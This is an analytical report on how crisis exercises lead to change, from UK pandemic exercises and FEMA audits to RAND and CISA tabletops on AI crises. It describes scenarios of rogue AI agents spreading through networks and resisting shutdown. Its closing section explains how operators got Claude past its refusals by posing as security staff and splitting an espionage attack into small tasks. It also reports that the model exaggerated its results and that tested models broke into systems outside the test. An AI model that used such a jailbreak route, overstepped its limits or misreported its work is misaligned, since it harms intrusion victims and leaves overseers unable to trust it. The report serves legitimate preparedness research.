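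The UK government plans to hold exercises more often than the inquiry asked, but may take longer to report on them. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), it plans a national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. Reports may take up to 12 months to appear because debriefing, evaluation and approval take time. In mid-2025 officials were still working out how to build the archive.

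Exercise Pegasus is the first real test of these promises. Dalton (2025), a health minister, called it the largest pandemic simulation in UK history. It involved every government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums. Its core days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new virus. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, and the organisers consulted 2,000 members of the public.

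The design corrects two of Cygnus's main faults. Participants faced the virus when it first emerged, so they had to consider containing it. The virus was an enterovirus, so they could not rely on the influenza plan. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis and paralysis.

Pegasus was less demanding than a real pandemic. Baroness Finn, an opposition peer, pointed out in the House of Lords that the exercise took place on separate days over several months, whereas a pandemic exhausts people without a break. The minister replied that exercises are partly meant to ensure that the right people and processes are in place and that people know each other. That is a sensible aim, but Pegasus probably provides little evidence of how officials make decisions after ten weeks without a day off. A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026.

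Some findings had a quick effect. The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published in March 2026, draws on early results from Pegasus and includes improvements for England to make by 2030. It replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which Public Health England had suggested reviewing after Cygnus, but the readiness board had not managed to do so.

The government has done worse on publication. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, and the full report was scheduled for winter 2026, at least a year later. Even counted from the recovery phase in the summer, a three-month deadline would have expired by the end of November. Ministers therefore published their new strategy months before the findings it was meant to reflect. Without the full list of lessons, outsiders cannot check which ones the strategy covers, or count them as the inquiry did for Cygnus.

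Paying for training may be a more immediate problem for local responders. Lord Scriven, a vice-president of the Local Government Association, told the Lords that resilience forums were clearer about their roles after Pegasus but lacked the money to keep staff trained. The minister pointed to £460 million of long-term investment in health and said she hoped the government would turn to further funding issues after testing a new protocol for the forums.

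## Which features of an exercise lead to real change

The UK has redesigned its pandemic exercise and promised to run exercises more often and publish the results, on the assumption that this will improve responses. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by comparing how organisations changed after exercises with a particular feature and after exercises without it. The existing evidence comes from some studies of many exercises and a series of audits that counted how many weaknesses organisations had corrected.

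Chambers and colleagues come closest to asking which features matter. They excluded studies that reported only an exercise's findings, and drew their conclusions entirely from qualitative material, even where a study also had figures. Their advice on scenarios, participants and debriefs is therefore the judgement of people who run exercises. Much of it is sensible, but their work is not evidence that organisers who follow it get more weaknesses corrected.

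One of their 15 studies is much broader than most of the others. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes 31 tabletop exercises that the US research institute RAND ran with state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006. The scenarios included smallpox, plague and pandemic influenza. Each exercise lasted two to eight hours and had five to 44 participants.

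### Testing the plan itself

Every plan rests on assumptions about staff, equipment and who does what, and players usually notice a false assumption only when they have to rely on it. Most of the health departments in the RAND tabletops had some plan for treating extra patients at temporary sites, but these plans did not hold up under even modest questioning. One participant had tents and beds but said, "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them". Hospitals struggled to count their available staff because some nurses worked at several hospitals and could appear on each one's list. At a few sites, police officers learned during the exercise that they were responsible for transporting laboratory samples.

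Cyber plans could double-count responders in the same way. If three countries each plan to call the same private response company, all three plans look sound until an exercise activates them at the same time.

The best evidence that rehearsing with real plans affects a real response comes from a single emergency in Manchester, where hospitals used the draft plan they had rehearsed 54 days earlier. Testing a plan is a good way to find faults, but somebody still has to correct them. Participants in Exercise Cygnus also worked with their real plans and found them inadequate, yet most of the lessons had still not been fully implemented more than three years later.

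Real plans are hard to use in a large international exercise. Chambers and colleagues note that naming real people and organisations makes a scenario more convincing, while an invented country lets many groups reuse it. Dausey and colleagues found that even an outdated hospital name could distract players enough to take them out of their roles. In Locked Shields, the teams defend an invented ally, which works for testing their technical skill but doesn't test whether their own country's contact list is correct.

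### Operating rather than discussing

A drill can expose problems that a discussion would miss, because staff have to carry out each step instead of describing it. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* (Katz-Dana, Shiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a full drill that Israel's health ministry ran at Yoseftal Hospital in Eilat in October 2023. The evaluators found that there were no forms for ordering blood. Staff also never opened the holding area for patients, and team leaders were not communicating with the person in charge. In later simulations, relying on a single lift delayed helicopter evacuations. Managers in a discussion might have thought of one or two of these problems, but probably not the delay caused by the lift.

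Participants still tend to rate tabletops highly. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* describes pandemic influenza tabletops in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Participants there valued a better understanding of the threat, help with setting priorities, and relationships with other sectors and countries. They also wanted the theoretical responses grounded in more practical ones.

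Countries, too, mostly run tabletops. In *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020) analysed reports on 56 simulations that the WHO supported between 2016 and 2019. They counted 36 tabletops, ten command-post exercises, ten full-scale exercises and two drills (two reports covered two types each). Countries probably favour tabletops because they are cheap, although the WHO also advises countries to start with them and move on to more complex exercises later. Their popularity is therefore not evidence that they work better.

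Participants can rate a tabletop highly even when it misses faults, because they are mostly judging whether they learned something, and a tabletop is a good way to find out what a neighbouring agency does. Tabletops can also expose serious faults, as RAND's did, when a plan is empty or nobody is responsible for a decision, but they are much worse at revealing a missing form. Organisers can get more out of a discussion by forcing decisions. Dausey and colleagues recommend asking a specific question, such as whether to close the schools now, and giving the group a time limit to answer it.

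There is reasonably good evidence that operations-based exercises expose faults that discussion misses, but little evidence that organisations then correct more of them. Only two of the 15 studies in the Chambers review described operations-based exercises. Drills and full-scale exercises were more common among the 29 papers in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023), but the evaluators mostly relied on questionnaires. The literature lacks a study that gives similar organisations different types of exercise and follows them afterwards. Manchester staff credited the operations-based exercise more often, but the two exercises differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

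### Recency and repetition

The benefit of practice presumably fades as people forget and change jobs. For *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 health managers in Iran, who described frequent turnover and a failure to pass knowledge on to new managers. In such an organisation, a lesson lasts only if someone writes it into the plan.

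Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the benefit fades, and the Manchester study could not measure it. Of the 15 studies in the Chambers review, only one appears to have surveyed participants again six months later. Chambers and colleagues also point to a lack of guidance on what should trigger an exercise. A rewritten plan or the departure of several key people seems a better trigger than a fixed date, though nobody has tested that.

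Dausey and colleagues noticed that the health departments in the later years of their project did better. These departments were more sophisticated about detecting and investigating outbreaks, and had thought harder about where extra staff would come from. But RAND never ran an exercise with the same department twice, and federal money for preparedness kept coming throughout the project, so the improvement may have had little to do with exercises.

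Repeating an exercise is also of limited use when nobody fixes the problems it exposed before the next one. Health departments in the RAND tabletops fairly consistently identified gaps that earlier exercises or real events had already exposed. They said they had not fixed these gaps because they lacked time and did not know how to make the changes.

### Owners, deadlines and money

Audits of US national exercises give the most detail on follow-up. In 2007, the government's Top Officials 4 exercise simulated attacks with "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material. It produced 54 corrective actions. FEMA entered them in a database, and each department had to name a contact to make sure its actions were completed.

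Some departments never named a contact, according to *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. When a contact left, the department often appointed no replacement, and FEMA could not require one. FEMA managers told the inspectors that they had put more emphasis on running the exercises than on correcting the problems.

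FEMA also did badly with its own corrective actions from the 2007 and 2009 exercises. A 2012 audit by the same watchdog found that fewer than 40% of corrective actions from national exercises were complete, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *FEMA National Level Exercises Lessons Not Realized* (2012).

The weakness persisted despite several attempts to fix it. In 2009 GAO recommended procedures for documenting corrective actions from the exercises for the most senior officials, and it later closed the recommendation as implemented. In 2014 GAO was still calling for regular reports on the status of corrective actions, and in 2020 it found that FEMA had no formal mechanism to track them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026), officials have since introduced new systems that set time frames for completing after-action reports.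 That should help, but finishing a report on time does not ensure that the problems it identifies are fixed.

The audits together are fairly convincing evidence that findings tend not to be acted on when nobody is responsible for them, but they don't show that assigning responsibility is enough. The board handling the lessons of Exercise Cygnus had a work plan and a deadline, but its staff moved to other work. The department behind Cyber Storm eventually completed everything on its list, yet sharing technical details with other countries was still a problem in the 2024 exercise.

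The wording of a corrective action also affects whether it changes anything. Planners carried ten of the 54 actions from 2007 into the next national exercise, and five of those ten were for officials to "consider", "evaluate" or "investigate" something. An official could complete "Consider mechanisms to promote cross-jurisdictional coordination by public affairs officials" in one meeting without anyone changing how they work. Copper and colleagues found that some of the most frequent recommendations were to hold regular training and exercises and to write an action plan, and they warn that such broad recommendations may be hard to act on.

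The case for giving each finding a budget rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. Copper and colleagues call the implementation of recommendations "a persistent challenge" and want countries to build them into national plans and budgets. That makes sense, because an unfunded correction has to compete with everything else an agency does. Money would have helped the US health departments that lacked time, but perhaps not those that did not know how to make the change. RAND's facilitators therefore started closing each exercise by having the department choose up to three priorities and draft a plan for them. This step is easy to add, but the facilitators did not return to any department for a second exercise, so they could not test whether the plans had worked.

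### Publication and candour

Publishing the findings lets people outside the organisation ask what has been done about them. This may have helped after Cyber Storm, when GAO publicly counted the open actions and the department then finished them. Officials did not publish the Cygnus report until 2020, so councils and care homes could not press for changes that affected them. But ENISA published its 2024 findings about the simulated gas incident without giving them an owner or deadline. These three cases differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have compared published and unpublished exercises systematically.

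Publicity can also make an exercise less honest. Dausey and colleagues warn that some players may hold back ideas or play safe when certain people are present. They were thinking of colleagues from other agencies. Applying the warning to the press and parliament is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because an official who expects to read about a mistake in the newspaper will probably stick to the script. Keeping groups apart also has a drawback. When facilitators brought in some participants, notably the police, only at later stages, the feedback was mostly critical because people felt they had missed a chance to learn and build a team.

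Governments often keep exercise reports to themselves. The Congressional Research Service notes that reports on the results of US national exercises are not public. Even the WHO received reports on only 56 of the 117 simulations it supported, while it received them for 42 of 63 reviews of real emergencies. Copper and colleagues suggest that countries may keep reports on security-sensitive scenarios internal.

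This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know even whether an exercise took place. Goniewicz, van der Wal and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on health security in the EU and the wider European Economic Area for *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*. They found policies and established mechanisms more often than evidence that these had been exercised or used in real events. They sensibly do not treat missing public evidence as proof that a capability is missing.

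An exercise can protect candour and still allow outside pressure if each relies on a separate document. Participants need protection for what they said and did during the exercise, while outsiders mainly need a list of faults with the owner, due date and current status of each. GAO's audit of Cyber Storm was able to count the unfinished actions without reporting which player had made which mistake. A government could publish such a list every six months, leaving out only faults that an attacker could exploit. This is untested, but it would cost little to try.

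### Independent observers

People who grade their own exercise have reason to be lenient, and participants often overlook what they did not do, as the gap between players' ratings and observers' notes in Cyber Europe 2024 suggests. In Eilat, the ministry's evaluators, not the hospital's managers, identified the faults that shaped the hospital's training. Dausey and colleagues also valued outsiders with no stake in local relationships, but they call this an impression because they never tried an exercise without them.

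An independent observer is less useful if a facilitator is coaching the players. RAND's staff first assumed that one exercise could train people, build relationships and evaluate performance, but they found that these aims conflict. If players choose a flawed response, a trainer should pause and help them think again, but the evaluator is then no longer measuring what they would have done alone. For this reason, Chambers and colleagues recommend choosing one primary aim, yet most of the exercises they reviewed had several. Organisers who want to do both can evaluate players first and train them afterwards.

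This is decent evidence that outside observers notice different things, but it doesn't show that organisations correct more faults because an outsider pointed them out. An outsider who returns two years later with the list, as GAO did, may matter more than one who watches the exercise.

### Replaying the part that failed

The hospital in Eilat also provides the clearest example of a replay. After the ministry's first drill, 80 doctors and nurses practised trauma skills and then responded to medium-sized simulated attacks, and the hospital revised its procedure for mass casualties. The training ended with a hospital-wide simulation in which 45 patients arrived over two hours. Within about a week, the ministry ran a second full drill.

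This time staff ordered blood with the right forms, used the holding area and kept in touch with the person in charge. That is much stronger evidence that the faults were gone than a ticked box in a tracking system would have been. But this was one hospital preparing for wartime attacks, with no comparison group, and the second drill came too soon to show whether the improvement lasted. Staff may also have known what the evaluators would look for.

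US national exercises have done much less of this. Planners carried only ten of the 54 actions from 2007 into the 2009 exercise, because the 2009 exercise dealt with keeping terrorists out of the country and most of the other actions concerned radiation, emergency response or recovery. FEMA officials defended the change of theme as a way to test every capability over time. That is a reasonable defense, because a government that only rehearses for its last failure will be unprepared for a different one. Other agencies also ran radiological exercises that covered some of the remaining topics.

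Still, rotating themes can leave a fault untested for years. Because of Covid-19, FEMA cancelled most of the 2020 national exercise, which focused on cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the next one built around cyberattacks began in April 2026 and will end in 2027.

*FEMA's Management of Corrective Actions and Lessons Learned from National-Level Exercises* (2012), a report by the DHS Office of Inspector General, recommended that FEMA confirm completed corrective actions through exercises or real events, and FEMA agreed. Such checks need not wait for the next big exercise, since the drills in Eilat took a day each and two countries could replay a single failed warning in an hour.

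### How strong the evidence is

None of these features has strong evidence. Strong evidence would require comparing similar organisations with and without the feature. In the table, "moderate" means that different kinds of evidence agree, including an audit or a real emergency. "Limited" means one good case, or several cases with the same weakness. "Weak" means mostly opinion, argument or conflicting cases.

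| Feature | Strength of evidence | Main support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner and deadline | Moderate | US audits found many actions unfinished where nobody had to follow them up | An organisation can finish its list and still have the problem |
| Testing the actual plan | Moderate | Manchester hospitals used the plan they had rehearsed | One emergency, 54 days after the exercise |
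| Operating rather than discussing | Moderate for finding faults, weak for correcting them | Drills exposed practical faults, such as missing forms | No direct comparison with tabletops |
| Replaying the failed part | Limited | Clear improvement at the hospital in Eilat | One site, and no check on whether it lasted |
| Independent observers | Limited | Observers noticed failures that players did not report | Little sign that organisations correct more as a result |
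| Recency and repetition | Weak | Later RAND tabletops went better, and returning Cyber Europe players felt better prepared | Other causes could explain both |
| Publication | Weak | Completion of the Cyber Storm list after a public audit | It may make participants less candid |
| Dedicated budget | Weak | Advice from WHO analysts | Nobody has tested it |

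## What AI crisis exercises have found

Nearly all the evidence on crisis exercises comes from rehearsals for cyberattacks, bombings and epidemics. Since 2024 a few organisations have also rehearsed crises involving AI systems, usually in tabletop exercises lasting a few hours. The players had trouble agreeing on whether they faced a crisis, who had caused it and how far to believe the company that built the system. A real response might stall on the same questions. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether the AI exercises made anyone better at responding.

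### Three governments and a model called FlowGPT

RAND Europe, the European arm of the institute that ran the US health tabletops, held three AI tabletops with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Its partners were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in each session.

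The simulated crisis had two turns. In the first, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer. In the second, a competing model with the same capabilities and few safeguards was released with open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

That second release took away most of the government's influence. A government can press a company to block accounts, tighten safeguards or suspend a service, but it can't control thousands of copies on strangers' computers this way. Exercises in which the developer ends the crisis by switching the system off would not test for this problem.

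The scenario was about misuse, so it differs from both versions of the port example. The criminals apparently didn't need to take over the model, and the model wasn't acting against its users' wishes, so the officials didn't have to work out whether an AI system had gone wrong by itself.

Instead of responding, participants spent time debating when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis. That point is hard to identify because the harm can be spread across many small incidents. If criminals used one model to break into 400 dental practices, garages and town halls in a month, each victim would report an ordinary break-in, and no single report would be serious enough to alert a minister.

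Shamir and colleagues recommend agreeing on escalation thresholds in advance. This should shorten debate over when to escalate but probably won't end it. In Cyber Storm IX, US agencies already had a national scoring system and still disagreed over whether the simulated attack was "High" or "Severe".

The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks independently, and they knew only what the developer chose to tell them. A company in that position has an obvious reason to play down the danger. In this scenario the government had one too, because acting against the developer meant admitting that it had backed the wrong model and accepting the political and economic damage.

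The FlowGPT scenario's assumption that a government can't check for itself is realistic for most governments, though too pessimistic for the UK. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a comparison of 24 countries (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025. The paper's assessment is that fewer than 40% of the 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for testing AI systems by attacking them and for auditing their safety.

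RAND researchers in the United States saw a similar dependence in six runs of an exercise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Then a leading American company announced that its system had reached AGI and asked for government support. The players had to decide whether to believe the company, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly.

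Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. That could work with domestic developers but would work much less well in most cross-border incidents, because the leading developers are in the United States and China and other governments do not fund them. In the exercise, each country played the developer's home government. A Dutch official is much more likely to face an incident involving a foreign company, and would have to ask another government for help or rely on being an important customer.

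### Cooperation with other countries

The officials concluded that they needed other countries' help but that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Shamir and colleagues recommend multilateral arrangements that governments can activate quickly. The recommendation is sensible, but the exercise is limited evidence that negotiations would be too slow, because each session was for officials from one country and apparently included no foreign governments to negotiate with. Presumably the players expected the delay or the scenario imposed it, and the exercise could not measure how long a real agreement would take.

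Players also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, possibly including adversaries. A small group can exchange more detail, but if criminals are using a model that anyone can download, the next victims may be outside the group. Cyber Storm IX suggests that even a small group would share cautiously, since governments in that exercise often considered technical details too sensitive to send to allies.

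Some of the other gaps were domestic. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide what to protect first. The players also found that giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical information was more useful than issuing a broad warning or saying nothing. Governments could work on both the assessment and the targeted information without an international agreement or another exercise.

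### An attack with no known author

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is closer to a case of a misbehaving AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

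In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and intelligence agencies cannot establish who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that autonomous AI agents, systems that act over many steps without a person directing them, carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

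Players wanted very different responses depending on who they thought was behind the attack:

| Suspected source | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

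Players saw these responses as mutually exclusive because a government would find it very hard to mobilise its forces against China while asking Chinese officials to help shut down networks. If it guessed wrong in the first week, it might alienate the country whose cooperation it needed most. Players in every run therefore wanted the United States to invest in attributing AI-enabled attacks quickly, including working out whether an attack was deliberate or accidental.

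Attribution came up every time, which is unsurprising because the organisers withheld the culprit's identity and invited players to discuss it. The more useful finding is that the responses were incompatible. This happened both in a group made up entirely of current and former officials and in one where nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, so it probably wasn't specific to one group.

Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards stronger action and disruptive preventive measures. This is dangerous because governments would be more tempted to act forcefully when they were unsure whom to act against.

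Attribution did not decide everything, however. Players identified some "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles

So the conflict was mainly over diplomatic and military action. The three ports with faulty inspection software could likewise stop using it and open the containers by hand before anyone knew whether a smuggler had altered the software. Their governments could also warn each other, provided the warning described what had happened without naming a culprit. An early message such as "Are you seeing this too?" would be suitable whichever of the three explanations was true.

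Smith and colleagues sometimes record how many runs raised an issue, which helps to separate common concerns from one group's idea:

| Issue | Runs that raised it |
|---|---|
| Who was responsible | 4 of 4 |
| Whether further attacks were coming | 4 of 4 |
| How to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them | 4 of 4 |
| A back channel to China for a rogue AI agent | 4 of 4 |
| How the public would react | 2 of 4 |
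| Whether normal communications could still be trusted | 1 of 4 |

An issue can be important even if it comes up in few runs. Players in all four runs planned to coordinate with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but only one run included a warning that the AI agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed to do so. An operations-based exercise could make players deal with this problem by cutting off their phones and email.

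Players were also unsure how a targeted shutdown would work. The government would have to know which connected machines were in use, reach the companies that made them and trust that the off switch still worked. Many of the robots would be imports, so even a domestic shutdown could depend on a foreign manufacturer in another time zone.

Smith and colleagues also found that players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others pointed out that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Both groups that discussed public messaging agreed it would matter, but neither decided what the message should be.

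Players in another RAND scenario gave more weight to familiar emergency measures. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. Its accidental release caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural outbreak and would benefit hospitals even if they did not know the virus's origin.

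### CISA's two tabletops

RAND's players were mostly analysts and officials discussing what a government should do. In 2024 the US cyber agency CISA ran two tabletop exercises that included companies. The June session took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA listed Amazon Web Services, Cisco, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants.

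The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans with companies, other agencies and foreign governments, organised the exercise. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from a typical hack. One reason, Clayton Romans of CISA told CyberScoop, is that an incident could affect the AI system itself or another system that an AI had created. The JCDC held the exercise partly to agree on vocabulary with AI companies that were new to this kind of cooperation.

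That aim matters when two organisations have to act on the same report, even if it seems small for a four-hour exercise. If a developer says that its model is "compromised", a CSIRT will probably look for an intruder. But the developer may mean that users have found a way around the safeguards, in which case there is no intruder.

The exercises led to an AI security playbook. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the playbook was to include lessons from the exercises, and the second tabletop tested a draft with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the playbook in January 2025, a few weeks after its target of the end of 2024. It guides companies that voluntarily share information about AI-related cyber incidents with CISA and its partners.

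CISA's exercises are more clearly linked to its playbook than BlueOLEx is to the EU Blueprint, because CISA held them partly to write the playbook. Testing a draft before publication is also good practice. However, CISA has released the scenarios but apparently no after-action report, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the draft failed or what changed as a result.

The playbook also depended on JCDC staff. A company following it needs someone there to receive its report, ask for missing details and pass a warning on. In July 2025 CISA's contract with the technology firm ICF expired, and the JCDC lost more than 100 support contractors. One person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that about ten remained. Experienced government employees may have kept up the contacts and procedures, and the published playbook still has some use without the contractors. Follow-up work on Exercise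 Cygnus similarly lost momentum when officials moved to no-deal Brexit planning.

CISA has also been missing from the government's newer work on AI security. Geller (2026) noted its absence in October 2026 in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, experts warned that the new task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Those operators helped test the draft playbook, so the task force risks having to rebuild those relationships.

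A replacement channel may be coming. According to ExecutiveGov, the Department of Homeland Security has planned an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to coordinate intelligence about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure sectors. The centre could take on the playbook if it were made responsible for updating and exercising it. But if the centre only shares threat intelligence and doesn't coordinate incident response, the playbook would still have no owner.

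CISA's series was also about cyber incidents. Its stated objectives concern security incidents involving AI-enabled systems, so they fit a compromised system better than a misbehaving one. A company could follow a security playbook perfectly and still not know whom to tell when a model misbehaves without being attacked.

### How many countries have rehearsed

According to public accounts, officials from a few countries have taken part in AI crisis exercises since 2024. US officials joined tabletops run by CISA and RAND. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played the FlowGPT scenario. In the 2025 APCERT drill, response teams from the Asia-Pacific region handled malicious code that generative AI had produced unintentionally. Other countries have probably taken part too, since governments often keep exercises private.

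The broadest attempt to count AI crisis exercises is a November 2026 comparison of 24 countries by Qiao and colleagues, written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They searched public sources for evidence up to the end of August 2026. Two of their 130 detailed indicators concern exercises: whether a country has run an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and whether it has joined a multinational one.

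Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for exchanging AI risk information and holding joint exercises. They combine the indicators into broader categories and give each country a tier from S (the highest) to D. The published results do not list the countries that met either indicator.

Under the scoring rules, a country could reach that level only if it had taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and had either an agreement with another country to share information about AI risks or a joint safety notice. At most seven countries therefore met both conditions. More than seven may have joined an exercise, because a country that had done so without an agreement or a joint notice would fall into a lower tier.

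About 40% of the countries, or roughly ten, had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents at home. To qualify, a country needed an emergency plan that covers AI, a record of having handled a real incident, and one further element, such as formal coordination between agencies. This figure is even weaker evidence about exercises, because a country could qualify without holding one.

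The data could err in either direction. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a classified exercise would not count. The "AI scenario" category is also broad. The researchers name APCERT's exercise reports as a source, so a technical drill on malicious code could count the same as a rehearsal of warning other countries. The sample also leaves out the Netherlands, one of the few countries with a well-documented AI tabletop exercise.

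Still, the general finding that joint exercises lag behind other forms of cooperation is credible. More than half of the same countries had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international AI governance, such as through standards bodies and joint statements. Attending a meeting takes less work than testing whether a warning gets through, and it is less embarrassing if something goes wrong. Qiao and colleagues recommend joint exercises on AI and cite Polaris II, a multinational health exercise the WHO held in April 2026, as an example of how to test information flows and coordination across borders.

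### What the AI exercises could not test

Most of these exercises represented only one government. The Robot Insurgency players wanted a back channel to China, but nobody played a Chinese official who might suspect that the United States had released the agents or demand evidence before shutting anything down. The FlowGPT players could decide to warn other countries without finding out how those countries would respond. CISA included international participants, but its published description does not identify them.

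The NATO exercise in Bydgoszcz came closer to the conditions of a real cross-border response because, according to FDD, some players took part in Poland and others joined remotely from their home countries. Players had difficulty working across time zones, which a single-country tabletop exercise would not have revealed, however good its scenario.

All the AI exercises described here, apart from the APCERT drill, were discussions. In a discussion, a player can recommend isolating a data centre without having to identify the building, find out which hospitals and banks rely on it, reach the operator at night or establish whether the government has the power to order a shutdown. The Israeli hospital drill exposed practical faults because staff had to carry out the response. No comparable drill has tested a government's plan to shut down an AI system.

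The organisers also invented the facts. In Robot Insurgency, the players got a firm answer about the culprit after one week, whereas a real investigation might produce a probable answer after three months, or conflicting answers from two countries. In the FlowGPT scenario, an open-weight model was exactly as capable as its rival. These simplifications help a group reach a decision in two hours, but they determine what it has to decide. The exercises cannot show how likely such crises are, and Smith and colleagues say they chose to focus on losing control of AI because the potential harm is so large.

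Some findings depend much less on the invented facts. If officials in an exercise don't know which agency can order a shutdown, or which infrastructure is most exposed, they don't know it in their real jobs either. These gaps deserve more weight than players' opinions about a rogue agent's psychology, which had to rest almost entirely on the scenario.

The choice of players also matters. According to RAND's table, only 17 of the 50 people who took part in Robot Insurgency were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Outside experts may see problems that officials miss, but they can't show how a particular department would behave. In the AGI exercise, players who worried more about falling behind China favoured speeding up American development, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding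 with China. Different players could therefore have produced different recommendations.

Most of the evidence also comes from one institution. RAND ran the FlowGPT, Robot Insurgency, AGI and virus exercises, using a method it calls "Day After", in which players face a crisis over two turns. Its repeated runs usefully show which concerns arise in several groups. But the conclusion that governments need independent technical expertise, reached in different RAND exercises, would have stronger support if unrelated organisers had reached it using different methods.

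AI companies have also been planning for such crises. Curi (2026) reported on the industry's private preparations for a worst case in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. These preparations are encouraging if they mean a developer will have people ready to answer a foreign government's call. But governments and companies that prepare separately may make false assumptions about each other, such as about which of them will tell the public first.

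The organisers of these exercises have not retested the same people to see whether they improved. RAND used different participants in its repeated runs, and analysed the issues they raised instead of scoring their performance. That suited RAND's aim of exploring an unfamiliar problem, but it means the reports contain reactions and ideas, with no measure of behaviour in a later incident. CISA's test of its draft playbook comes closest to a follow-up, but it tested the document more than the people.

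Smith and colleagues planned to run Robot Insurgency again with changes, such as letting players attribute the attack quickly. If only some groups had that ability, RAND could check whether faster attribution leads to better decisions or only to more confident ones. The comparison would be fairer if RAND assigned the groups at random and defined a good decision beforehand. The exercise would still be a discussion among Americans, but it would test a capability that players in all four runs said they needed.

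## How AI incidents differ from the emergencies exercises were built for

Organisers of AI tabletops had to invent their incidents, but since 2025 there have been real incidents to compare with the invented ones. In one, a state-sponsored group used an AI model to break into organisations in several countries. In others, models that a company or government was testing broke into systems unrelated to the test. These cases show which parts of a response would be new to people who have trained on ordinary cyberattacks, but they can't show whether exercises help.

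### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

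Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, it worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

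Anthropic took ten days to map the operation. In that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity.

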